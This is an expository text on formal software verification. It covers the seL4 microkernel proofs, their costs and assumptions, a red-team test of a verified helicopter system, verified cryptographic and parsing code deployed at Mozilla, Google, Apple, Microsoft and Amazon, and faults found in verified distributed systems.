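An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. A microkernel keeps this privileged code as small as possible. The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language in 2009. Its device drivers, except for a timer driver, run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token stored in the kernel that gives the program particular rights over a particular object.

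The proof, as Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe it, connects three descriptions of the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle. The scheduler, which decides which thread (a running program or part of one) gets the processor next, shows how they differ:

| Description | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
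| Executable specification | searches the queues from the highest priority down, takes the first thread that is ready, and picks the idle thread if there is none |
| C code | does the same search with pointers, arrays and tightly packed data |

The executable specification began as a prototype in the programming language Haskell. Kernel designers could run it on simulated hardware, and a tool could translate it into Isabelle. Programmers then rewrote the prototype in C by hand, because Haskell's supporting software was bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify. An error in the translation from Haskell would not weaken the guarantee, because the proof concerns the translated version and the C code.

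Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. It follows that the C code refines the abstract specification. As in CompCert, each proof relates the states of two programs, but it starts from the more detailed one. For every step the C code can take, there must be a step that the specification allows. The opposite direction would fail for the scheduler, because the abstract specification permits many choices and the code makes only one. (The seL4 papers call their direction "forward simulation", the term Leroy uses for the opposite one.)

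As a result, any Hoare triple that is true of the abstract specification is also true of the C code. The proof also shows that the kernel never follows a null pointer and that every call to it eventually returns. In the model, a user's program can make any change to the memory and registers it has access to, so the theorem covers malicious programs too.

Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic might say the kernel simply has the same bugs as its specification. The scheduler partly supports this objection. The abstract specification allows a scheduler that always picks the idle thread, so that no useful work is ever done, and only the executable specification rules it out. Klein and colleagues reply that the abstract specification is easier to examine than the C code because it is a third the size and uses simpler concepts. Their later security proofs are a better answer.

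### The work done by invariants

Most of the proof concerned invariants. The scheduler keeps its threads in lists where each entry points to the next and previous entries. Removing a thread works only if these pointers agree. An update briefly breaks this agreement and then restores it, as the division loop did with its invariant. But the prover must also show that no other part of the kernel overwrites these pointers, so each invariant becomes a claim about the entire kernel.

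Klein and colleagues proved more than 150. Some say that objects in memory never overlap, or that a reference to a thread really leads to a thread. The hardest depend on how seL4 in particular works. For example, before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to an old object there. Searching the whole memory would be slow. The kernel instead keeps a tree that records which capabilities derive from which, and checks only whether the capability for the region has any descendants. Three invariants, slightly simplified here, make this check sufficient:

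- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
- Every capability to an object in the region descends from the capability for the region.
- If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first.

If the region's capability has no descendants, the second invariant implies that no capability to any object in the region exists. The first invariant then implies that those objects contain no references. The third implies that nothing refers to them, because anything that is referred to must contain a reference back. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory after one local check, although the proof must also show that reusing it preserves all the invariants.

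To make the kernel easier to prove, its designers had it run on one processor and handle interrupts only at a few chosen points, where the code checks whether one is waiting. The programmers also avoided some features of C, such as `goto` and calls through function pointers. Klein and colleagues thought that such restrictions often improved the design. They measured seL4 passing a message in 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unproved kernel. The proof did not yet cover the version that achieved this speed, but a later proof did.

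### Faults found along the way

By the time the proof of the C code began in earnest, students had used the kernel in their projects and programmers were adapting it to Intel processors. This work had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144. In one, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one place in the code checked for zero. Most of the others were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or changes that a programmer had made in one place and forgotten in another. Many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

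None of the 144 defects was a flaw in an algorithm, because the earlier proof, between the two specifications, had already dealt with those. That proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half corrected faults such as missing checks on what a user's program had supplied, and the rest made the proof easier. The figures show how many simple mistakes can survive in code that competent people already use, but not how proof compares with thorough testing, because the 16 defects were found in ordinary use rather than by a systematic search.

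The whole proof took about 20 person-years. On an opening slide for their *seL4* talk, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) claimed "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to the words "conditions apply".

### From C code to machine instructions

One condition of the proof was that GCC had compiled the kernel correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes two attempts to remove this condition. One was to compile the verified kernel with the verified compiler, but the resulting kernel crashed because the instructions to the linker relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee.

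They easily repaired that, but a deeper problem remained. A kernel has to do some things that the C standard does not define, such as treating an ordinary number as a memory address. seL4's proof used a model of C that allows this. As far as Klein and colleagues understood, CompCert's model did not, so under that model the kernel was a program that could go wrong. CompCert's theorem did not cover such programs, so the two theorems, though both true, could not be combined.

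The second attempt kept GCC and checked its output. A tool translated the compiled instructions of each function into logic, using a model of the ARM processor that other researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Automatic solvers then tried to prove that the instructions do only what the C code allows. With GCC set to optimise moderately, the proofs succeeded for every function covered by the original proof except those that control the hardware directly. At the higher setting normally used for the kernel, they succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. The guarantee no longer depended on GCC being correct, but it did depend on the checking tool detecting any mismatch.

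### Integrity and confidentiality

The functional correctness proof shows that the kernel follows its specification, but not that a kernel following the specification is secure. One security property is integrity, which means that a program cannot change anything it has no authority to change. Klein and colleagues described a system's intended rights in a policy, for example that one program may write to a region of memory and another may only read it. They proved for the abstract specification that no program can acquire more authority than a suitable policy gives it, and that no call to the kernel makes a change the policy forbids. The refinement proof extended this result to the C code. The work took 7.4 person-months, far less than the functional correctness proof.

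Confidentiality, which means that programs cannot read what they have no right to read, was harder because refinement doesn't always preserve it. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a public value to either 0 or 1, and the code does this:

```
if secret = 0 then public := 1 else public := 0
```

Both outcomes are allowed, so the code refines the specification, but anyone who sees the public value learns something about the secret. Klein and colleagues therefore had to remove every free choice from the specification if a program could see its result. They also changed the scheduler, because its decisions could depend on what the programs were doing and so pass information between them. The new scheduler runs groups of programs in a fixed rotation.

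Confidentiality can't be judged from a single run, so the proof compares two runs that may differ in anything an observer isn't allowed to learn. It shows that after each step the observer still sees the same thing in both. The proof covers very little of what a program might infer from how long an operation takes, because the model doesn't represent time. The model also leaves out leaks through hardware such as caches.

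### What the theorems assume

The two papers list their assumptions openly:

| What has to be right | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler and linker | assumed | replaced by trust in the checking tool |
| Assembly code written by hand | assumed | assumed |
| Management of caches and address translation | assumed | assumed |
| Start-up code, about 1,200 lines | assumed | assumed |
| Hardware | assumed | assumed |

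Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that people carefully reviewed the unproved low-level code by hand. Klein and colleagues also argued only informally that the kernel always has a consistent view of its own memory. The security theorems also require that someone set up the system according to the policy and that devices not write directly to memory. For confidentiality, every interrupt except the timer's must be off, so a driver has to check its device repeatedly for events.

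Klein and colleagues write that the "corpses of security proofs" litter the history of their field. They say proofs fail when the logic is faulty, the assumptions are unrealistic or the property doesn't mean what people thought it meant. A proof assistant practically eliminates faulty logic, but not the other two problems.

### The attack on the helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested some of these assumptions in practice in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how engineers rebuilt its mission computer on seL4. They separated critical functions such as flight planning from the software that communicates with the outside world, and put older and proprietary programs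 inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Linux. The policy gave the virtual machine too few rights to damage the rest of the system, even if an attacker controlled it completely.

A Red Team of professional attackers then received full administrator access to that Linux system, as if they had already broken in. They could not get out of the virtual machine or disturb the rest of the helicopter's software. The same team had successfully attacked the original versions of the programme's test vehicles. The helicopter also made successful test flights with seL4.

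The account comes from seL4's own developers, who say that the trial does not prove security. It does suggest that their assumptions were realistic enough for the system to withstand skilled attackers who started from inside the machine. It doesn't show how much of the protection came from the proof, because the engineers had changed the design as well as the kernel. An unproved microkernel with the same separation might also have stopped this team, but they weren't given one to attack.

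## Why the proofs cost so much

seL4's developers spent 2.2 person-years designing and programming the kernel, and about 20 proving that it meets its specification. At 220 working days a year, that is roughly 4,400 days for 8,700 lines of C, or half a day of a specialist's time per line. The proof came to about 200,000 lines, 23 for every line of code.

This group recorded who worked on what, and when, in more detail than most, so its figures show which parts of the work took the most effort. But one research project can't show how much effort proofs take in general.

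### Where the twenty years went

Klein and colleagues divide the effort as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Proof tools, libraries and other reusable groundwork | 9 |
| Producing the two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

A second kernel could reuse the groundwork. Klein and colleagues projected that a repeat would take 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including work on the kernel itself.

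Invariants took up 80% of the third row, or 6.4 person-years, nearly three times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Showing that the two specifications matched took the remaining 1.6. The C proof took less effort because it could rely on invariants already proved one level up. A team at UCLA had the same difficulty in the 1970s with a secure version of Unix. After five person-years it had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the code proofs, and it too reported that invariants dominated the work.

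The earlier proofs saved varying amounts of work on later ones. The integrity proof took about a tenth of the effort the group estimated for a proof directly about the C code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, over five times as much work as integrity, and 18.5 of those went into removing free choices from the specification and repairing the proofs that this broke.

The survey *QED at Large* (2020) reports that the specifications and proofs had reached 480,000 lines by 2014. By comparison, the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, is about 60,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems.

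### Other systems, other ratios

IronFleet, a pair of distributed systems that Microsoft Research proved correct in 2015, had about 5,000 lines of code and 39,000 of proof, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. The work took 3.7 person-years. CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale that runs on several processors at once, had 6,500 lines of C and assembly language and on the order of 100,000 lines of specification and proof, a ratio of perhaps 15 to 1.

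These ratios are only loosely comparable. IronFleet's developers used an automatic solver, so they had fewer small steps to write out. Projects also differ in whether they count libraries.

A team's measured productivity can depend more on what it sets out to prove than on how it counts. Praxis averaged 38 lines a day on the core of Tokeneer, about twenty times the rate for seL4, but it did not prove functional correctness, and Tokeneer has far fewer pointers to keep consistent.

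### What happens when the statement doubles

To budget for a proof, a manager needs to estimate its size. The seL4 group looked for a way to do this in three studies of its own records.

In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues compared the size of the specification and the code behind each kernel call, and found that the two rise together. Function points, a standard industrial measure, which they calculated from the user manual, predicted code size poorly. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found across nine related projects that effort grows in proportion to the number of lines of proof.

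In the third study, *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems used to build a large proof. They found, worryingly, that the length of a lemma's proof grows with the square of the number of distinct definitions its statement involves.

Suppose a statement with 100 definitions has a 200-line proof that takes two weeks:

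| Definitions in the statement | Lines of proof | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 200 | 800 | 8 |
| 400 | 3,200 | 32 |

Invariants are one likely reason that proof effort grows with the square of system size. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a system with 10 operations and 15 invariants has 150 combinations to prove. Doubling both numbers gives 600. But if the doubled system divides into two halves that can't affect each other, each half has only its own 150 combinations, for a total of 300. Parnas's information hiding should therefore also reduce proof effort.

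The relation was much weaker until the researchers excluded definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Someone planning a project has to guess which definitions those are. The multiplier also varied widely between projects. Klein and colleagues mention a broader study of about 200 Isabelle developments. A quadratic relation fitted only about 50 of them well, although software proofs were prominent among those.

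*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the economics of proof, combines the three results into a rule that effort grows with the square of code size. The essay uses 8 person-years as an optimistic figure for a 10,000-line kernel. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many, so by this rule it would need 16 million times the effort, or 128 million person-years.

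That is an unreliable forecast, because the studies measured different things and the third concerned single lemmas, not whole systems. The rule also does badly on Paris Métro line 14. Starting from seL4's 20 person-years, it predicts about 1,500 person-years for line 14's 86,000 lines of Ada, but the proofs took 7.1 person-months. Writing the models took extra time, and train control is simpler than a kernel, but those differences hardly account for a factor of more than two thousand. The quadratic relationship applies better to tightly connected programs like seL4 than to large programs in general.

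### Languages, concurrency and experts

Proving something about a program requires a mathematical definition of its programming language. For COBOL, which banks and governments still use heavily, the essay found no adequate definition. Every vendor added its own extensions, so each version needs its own definition. Researchers who attempted one in the 1990s said it applied to only "40% of COBOL". Anyone who wanted to prove an old payroll program correct would first have to define its version of the language.

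C has usable definitions, but it makes proofs longer because two pointers may refer to the same memory. The seL4 group later designed a language called Cogent that forbids such sharing. Its compiler produces C code together with a proof that the translation is correct. Klein and colleagues report that Cogent cut the effort of verifying two file system operations by a third to a half. However, programmers had to do without loops and recursion and still had to write some data structures in C.

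Concurrency, in which several processes run at once, multiplies the work again. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders. A proof doesn't have to check each order separately, but it must show that no step by one process can invalidate something the other is relying on at the time. The essay says that the version of seL4 for several processors remains unproved because researchers lack frameworks for this kind of reasoning. The developers of CertiKOS did complete such a proof, which suggests that the obstacle is more the cost than a lack of frameworks.

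Few people can do this work. When a proof fails, the fault may lie in the code, the specification or only the attempted proof, and error messages often don't show which. Experts can write procedures that prove many similar obligations automatically, but Matichuk (2018) reports in *Automation for Proof Engineering* that most Isabelle users couldn't do this with the existing tools. He built a simpler language for writing such procedures and used it to shorten some of the seL4 proofs.

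### Keeping a proof up to date

After a program changes, its proof may no longer apply. The seL4 developers recorded what several changes cost them:

| Change | Programming | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing steps | 1 day | about a week or less |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 person-years |
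| Reply capabilities, under 5% of the code | not recorded | about 1 person-year |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to proof effort, as the last row shows. A reply capability is a token that lets a program answer one message, after which the kernel deletes it. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this. Now it also did so while delivering messages, when some of the conditions that the old proofs needed were false. The developers had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel, which took 17% of the original proof effort.

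De Millo and Maurer disagreed in 1979 about whether proofs survive changes to a program, and each was right about some of these cases. Maurer assumed that when one part of a program changes, the other parts keep their specifications, but this did not hold for reply capabilities.

A proof also reduces some maintenance work. Klein and colleagues point out that a verified implementation needs no bug fixes, which account for many of the changes to ordinary software. In one case they knew from the invariants that certain checks were unnecessary, so they reduced an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

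Proofs can break even when the code stays the same. Automatic solvers rely on rules of thumb, so a new version may fail to find a proof that the old one found. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a SPARK program that he had proved correct seven years earlier but that the latest prover could no longer verify. He expected the repair to take several days and put it off for years, until an AI agent did it in about an hour. Ochem is a senior executive at AdaCore, which sells the prover, so he had little reason to exaggerate the original problem but some reason to promote the AI repair.

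### When proof pays for itself

For a company that considers only money, the rule is simple:

```
loss avoided = (chance of a costly fault without proof
                − chance with proof) × cost of the fault

prove the program if the loss avoided exceeds the extra cost of proof
```

The proof of the seL4 kernel cost about $2.8 million at the group's rates. Suppose a manufacturer puts a similar kernel into a million devices, and a serious fault would mean recalling them all at $100 each. If a proof lowers the chance of a recall from 10% to 1%, it saves an expected $9 million, well above its cost. With only 200,000 devices it saves $1.8 million, and the manufacturer would do better to spend the money elsewhere. These probabilities are invented, and a recall can cost far more than the $100 million assumed for a million devices. Intel took a $475 million charge for the Pentium.

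Suppose a company's internal invoicing program has 100,000 lines, and its faults cost $50,000 a year in corrections and apologies. Suppose also that half that cost comes from misunderstood requirements, which proof would miss. A proof would then save at most $250,000 over ten years, or $2.50 a line. seL4's proof cost about $330 a line, so the price would have to fall more than a hundredfold before the company should consider it. Changes in tax rules would also keep adding to the cost.

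The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the proof suffers the loss. According to the essay, the maintainers of a free library that millions of programs use would bear most of the cost of a proof, while most of the benefit would go to others. A proof can therefore be worth far more than it costs without anyone having a reason to pay for it.

Practitioners report obstacles besides cost. In 2020, Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler published a survey of 216 people from industry and universities. Respondents generally considered formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main difficulties. This online survey probably reached few developers who had never thought of proving anything, so its results are better evidence of why interested people hold back than of why most programmers never begin.

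### Is the cost overstated?

The seL4 group thinks critics should compare the cost of proof with the cost of the evaluation that high-security software already goes through under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme with seven levels. Level 6 evaluation gives less assurance than the seL4 proof, and an industry rule of thumb puts it at $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million for the whole seL4 kernel. Klein and colleagues calculate that seL4 cost $362 a line, or about $3.1 million, including its design and all the new tools, and that a repeat would cost $127 a line.

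The comparison with ordinary software is less settled. The group put the cost of proof at about twice that of conventional development in 2014, and at about five times in 2017. The lower figure comes from dividing the projected 8 person-years for a repeat by a standard model's estimate of 4 for an unproved kernel. Dividing the 22.7 person-years that seL4 actually took by the same 4 gives nearly six. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the group, says that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, an earlier kernel that similarly skilled people wrote at a university without a proof. The post leaves out one-off spending on tools, which is fair for a company that can use the tools free of charge but not for one that has to build its own.

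The group has a good case when software must be certified, even though a rule of thumb is weak evidence and buyers may still demand an official certificate on top of the proof. A proof can look cheap compared with a bill like the one for the Darlington review. The invoicing company never pays for certification, so a proof can't save it that expense, and its customers report many of the faults for free.

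## Verified code in everyday use since 2015

Much of the proved code that people now run every day, usually without knowing it, is cryptography. Most of the rest decides which messages or requests a system should accept. Unlike an invoicing program, a routine that encrypts web traffic is short and implements a published mathematical definition that may not change for twenty years. One arithmetic slip in it may let an attacker recover a key. The same few files can go into billions of browsers, phones and servers, so a proof that no single company could justify for its own software costs almost nothing per user.

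### HACL\* in Firefox, Linux and Python

In 2016 Microsoft Research, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University started Project Everest to replace the software behind secure web connections with proved versions. The team wrote its cryptographic library, HACL\*, in F\*, a language whose tools pass most proof obligations to an SMT solver. An unproved translator turns the result into C. According to Fournet, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Project Everest*, the library has about 245,000 lines of source, including specifications and proofs, and yields about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is less than two lines of source per line of output, whereas seL4 needed 23 lines of proof per line of C. The comparison overstates HACL\*'s advantage, because the team often proved one general program and generated several versions for different processors.

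The proofs cover functional correctness, memory safety and timing leaks, which seL4's confidentiality proof hardly covered. If a program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of the key is 1, an attacker who times it can learn the key. HACL\* therefore marks which numbers are secret, and the proof tools reject any program that branches on a secret number, divides by it or uses it as an array index.

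Mozilla put HACL\*'s code for Curve25519, a method of agreeing on a secret key, into Firefox 57 in 2017. By 2025 about 17 algorithms in Firefox's cryptographic library came from HACL\*. The Linux kernel uses Project Everest's Curve25519 code in WireGuard, which creates private networks. Python adopted a large part of HACL\* after a security hole was discovered in 2022.

These users could copy a handful of files without adopting a whole library. The C was readable enough for them to review and, if the researchers ever disappeared, to maintain without the proofs. The code also had to be fast. The team's first proved assembly code for AES-GCM, which protects most web traffic, was 6.5 times slower than the version in OpenSSL, a widely used unproved library. The team then ported OpenSSL's code and proved the port correct. One member was convinced for two days that it was wrong in a corner case,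 then found the invariant that made it right. The proved version matched or beat the original's speed.

### From a one-line definition to fast code

Curve25519 multiplies numbers of up to 255 bits and keeps only the remainder after division by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. For any prime p, the definition takes one line:

```
mul(s, t) = (s × t) mod p
```

A typical processor handles 64 bits at a time, and division is slow. Experts therefore split the numbers into pieces, with sizes chosen so that no division is needed. The trick also works in decimal. Suppose we want the remainder of 47 × 86 = 4042 after division by 99. Since 100 leaves a remainder of 1, the 40 hundreds count as 40 ones, and the answer is 40 + 42 = 82.

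Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, work through the case p = 2¹²⁷ − 1. They write s as s0 + 2⁴³·s1 + 2⁸⁵·s2, and t in the same way. Multiplying them gives nine products. One of these, s1·t2, has to be multiplied by 2⁴³ × 2⁸⁵ = 2¹²⁸, which is twice 2¹²⁷. Since 2¹²⁷ leaves a remainder of 1, this term becomes 2·s1·t2. The other products fold up in the same way:

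```
lowest piece     s0·t0 + 2·s1·t2 + 2·s2·t1
middle piece     s0·t1 + s1·t0 + s2·t2        (times 2^43)
highest piece    s0·t2 + 2·s1·t1 + s2·t0      (times 2^85)
```

Programmers used to work out such formulas by hand for each prime and each kind of processor. Erbsen and his colleagues at MIT wrote the general method once, as a program that handles lists of pieces, and proved it correct in Coq. Their system, Fiat-Crypto, takes a prime and a word size and does in advance all the work that depends only on them. This removes the lists and loops and leaves a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications.

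Fiat-Crypto then calculates the range of every intermediate value. Two numbers no larger than 2³¹ can add up to 2³², one more than a 32-bit variable can hold, so Fiat-Crypto stores their sum in a 64-bit variable. The proof shows that the finished sequence matches the one-line definition. It doesn't cover the C compiler, and one generated program gave wrong answers on its first run because GCC had miscompiled it.

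The following times are for a complete Curve25519 multiplication on one Intel processor:

| Implementation | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| Fastest hand-written assembly | 121,444 |
| Assembly previously used in Chrome's library | 151,586 |
| Fiat-Crypto, C | 152,195 |
| HACL\*, C | 154,982 |
| Best-known hand-written C | 168,502 |

The generated code was about 10% faster than the hand-written C but took 25% longer than the fastest assembly, in which testing had turned up several bugs. The Everest team later verified a version based on the same design, and Fournet and colleagues report that it was faster than any other known at the time.

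Google adopted Fiat-Crypto for BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome and Android. BoringSSL's maintainers had not thought it worthwhile to modify the old 64-bit assembly. They used Fiat-Crypto to generate a new C version, without consulting Fiat-Crypto's developers, and added hand-written code that looks up precomputed values. The result was more than twice as fast for some operations because of the look-up tables, which Fiat-Crypto had made easy to try.

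In 2020 Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of all secure connections opened by web browsers used their code. *Fiat Cryptography*, an undated set of slides from the project, puts the share at "probably over 95%". Both are the developers' own estimates, and they count connections in which the arithmetic is proved correct, even though most of the other software handling the connection is not.

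### Apple's equivalence proofs

A company that already has fast code can prove that the code matches the algorithm's definition instead of generating new code. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standard algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The implementations are part of corecrypto, a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices.

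Apple's engineers rewrote the C code by hand as a model in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptography, and used an automatic tool called SAW to check that the model matched the code. Another tool translated the model into Isabelle, where the engineers had written out the official standard. They then proved the model equivalent to the standard in more than 50,000 steps. They proved each hand-written assembly routine equivalent to the C routine it replaces, which is easier than proving it directly against the standard.

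One published example adds two polynomials, coefficient by coefficient. The C code uses a loop over 16-bit numbers. The definition adds the two lists as machine words, which wrap round when they overflow. If both coefficients were 20,000, the code and the definition would both give −25,536 instead of 40,000. So besides proving that the two match, somebody has to show that the coefficients stay small as they pass from one routine to the next. In an early version of ML-DSA, the proof work uncovered a missing step that in rare cases let values leave their expected range and corrupt the result. Apple says its existing tests would not have caught the error.

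The proofs assume the compiler is correct. They also don't cover every message length for ML-DSA, because of a limitation in SAW. Apple relied on conventional testing and simulation to check for leaks of secret information.

### Reading messages from attackers

Microsoft's cloud runs many customers' virtual machines on the same physical computer. A malicious customer can try to take over that computer by sending malformed messages to the software that connects the virtual machines to the network. Project Everest's EverParse takes a description of the message format and generates the C code that checks incoming messages. *Programming with Proofs* (2020) reports proofs that this code accepts exactly the messages that fit the description, that its arithmetic doesn't overflow, and that it stays within its memory and never reads the same data twice.

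The last property matters because the sender may be able to change a message while the host is reading it. Suppose the host has room for 64 bytes, reads a length of 20 and approves the message. The sender then changes the 20 to 5,000, and the host reads the length again and copies 5,000 bytes into the 64-byte space. Code that reads each byte only once can't pick up a changed length after the check. Microsoft's engineers would not deploy EverParse until the proofs covered this property.

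In *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi (2022) describe replacing handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols. The new parsers are 30,000 lines of C, generated from about 5,000 lines of description. Since 2021 they have checked the headers of every message entering or leaving the network software of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The product teams had allowed a slowdown of at most 2%, and some of the new code was faster than the old because it avoided copying data. In 2025 Fournet and colleagues reported years of use without incident.

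The only specification for some of these formats was the behaviour of the old code. The team had to read that code and run old and new versions side by side to find out which messages real systems sent. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) adds that commercial uses of such tools have mostly involved flat formats, in which each item gives its type and length, then its contents.

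### Amazon's access rules

Several years before Apple published its proofs, Amazon used SAW and Cryptol to verify code in s2n, the library that encrypts connections to many Amazon services. In 2018 Andrey Chudnov and colleagues described proofs about the random-number generator, the code that detects tampering with messages, and the order of messages when a connection opens. Amazon's systems rerun the proofs whenever a programmer changes the code, and the proofs usually need no repair. The library had only about 6,000 lines when Amazon released it in 2015, and the proofs covered part of it.

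Amazon's most heavily used proofs concern its customers' access policies, the rules for who may read or change their data. Suppose a policy lets staff read every file and lets anyone read files whose names begin with "p", which the author meant to stand for "public". Amazon's tool, Zelkova, turns the policy into a logical formula, and an SMT solver looks for a request from an outsider that the policy allows. It might find a request for a file named "payroll". Customers don't have to write a specification, because Amazon can check everyone's policies for the same problem, much as Microsoft wrote each driver rule once. By 2022 Amazon was running a billion of these queries a day.

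Amazon's engineers have modelled the behaviour of Cedar, a newer Amazon language for access rules, in the proof assistant Lean. They have proved, for example, that the model refuses a request whenever an applicable rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, so the engineers give randomly generated rules and requests to both the program and the model and look for different answers. Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the proofs had exposed 4 faults in the part of Cedar that checks rules for errors, and that random testing had found another 21 in various parts of Cedar.

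This is much stronger than ordinary testing, because the proved model supplies the right answer for every input. But the theorem is about the Lean model and applies to the Rust program only where the two agree. If one generated input in ten billion triggers a difference, a hundred million tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. If the Rust program mishandled names longer than 1,000 characters and the generator never produced one, no number of tests would find the bug. A full proof would have to show that the Rust code refines the model. Doing without that proof lets Amazon's programmers write and optimise ordinary Rust.

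Another Amazon team did prove the code it deployed, a program that decides about a billion times a second whether to allow a request to Amazon's cloud. The team spent four years rewriting the program in Dafny, a language built for proof, and then used tools to translate the result into Java. It also compared the new program with the old one on 10¹⁵ real requests, mainly to check that the specification matched the behavior customers already relied on. The new program replaced the old one in 2024 and ran three times as fast.

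### When suitable code stays unproved

Most of these programs have a short specification that rarely changes, and the proved code is small compared with the system around it. Millions of people share the cost, and a fault could expose them all. Microsoft's message formats and Amazon's request checker are partial exceptions because their engineers first had to work out the specification, but the existing behaviour was stable enough to write down.

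Bitcoin's signature library, libsecp256k1, has all these features. Its arithmetic uses one fixed prime, every full Bitcoin node depends on it, and nobody can reverse a theft. Bitcoin Core's *Replace Field Arithmetic* (2023) was a draft change that would apparently have brought in Fiat-Crypto's code. The objection on record concerned speed, not the value of proof. One contributor pointed out that the library's own C code contained an optimisation missing from Fiat-Crypto's output. A few hours later another contributor closed the draft "for now" and opened a new discussion about combining Fiat-Crypto with CryptOpt, a tool that searches for faster machine code and checks it against the proved version.

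For P-256, another widely used curve, the fastest hand-written assembly took about 550 cycles for a basic operation, while the best version of Fiat-Crypto's C took 1,143. Google replaced its own C code in BoringSSL with Fiat-Crypto's but kept the unproved assembly as an option for servers, where speed matters most and engineers can install corrections quickly. This was a real risk, because earlier versions of that assembly had contained faults.

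Project Everest also verified a software layer that detects a processor's features and picks the fastest suitable routine, but by 2025 no outside user had asked for it. Most already had unverified code that did this and recognised more processors.

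## Faults found in verified software

HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has had several faults since people began using it in 2017. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that he and his colleagues twice found errors in its specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found faults in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code, for example when they ran the library on a type of machine the developers hadn't tested.

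Bhargavan helped build HACL\*, so he might be lenient. Two studies by outsiders, who set out to find faults, give a fuller picture.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers agree on changes by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages that must work even when the network loses messages or delivers them twice. Programmers often get such protocols wrong. Three research projects, Verdi, Chapar and Microsoft's IronFleet, proved their implementations correct.

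*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes more than eight months of trying to break three such systems. The researchers read the code and specifications, and built a tool that made the network duplicate or reorder messages and the disk fail halfway through a write. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also tested for faults already known from unverified systems.

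"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 faults in three systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Eleven were in or beneath the layer of code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. In one of the 11, Verdi emptied its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. None of the 11 was in IronFleet, which had the least unproved code of the three.

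Two faults were in specifications, including IronFleet's, which didn't require the server to recognise repeated requests. Without that check, a client that asked the server to add 1 to a counter, got no reply and sent the request again could raise the counter by 2. IronFleet's code did include the check, but Fonseca and colleagues switched it off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed the proof. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to warn readers. Any application that relied on the specification alone could have gone wrong.

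The other three faults were in the proof tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's report at the number of errors. If the solver crashed, that number was zero and the crash message came after it, so the build program accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash, because someone had packaged it with the wrong libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors in the protocols and found none. They explain that proved code can go wrong only if a mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide a programmer's mistake. One of the 11 crashes shows a limit to this, because the proof covered a function's answer but not the memory it needed. The function, which Verdi's tools had generated from proved code, called itself once for every request that a lagging server had missed, and it ran out of memory when a server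 fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

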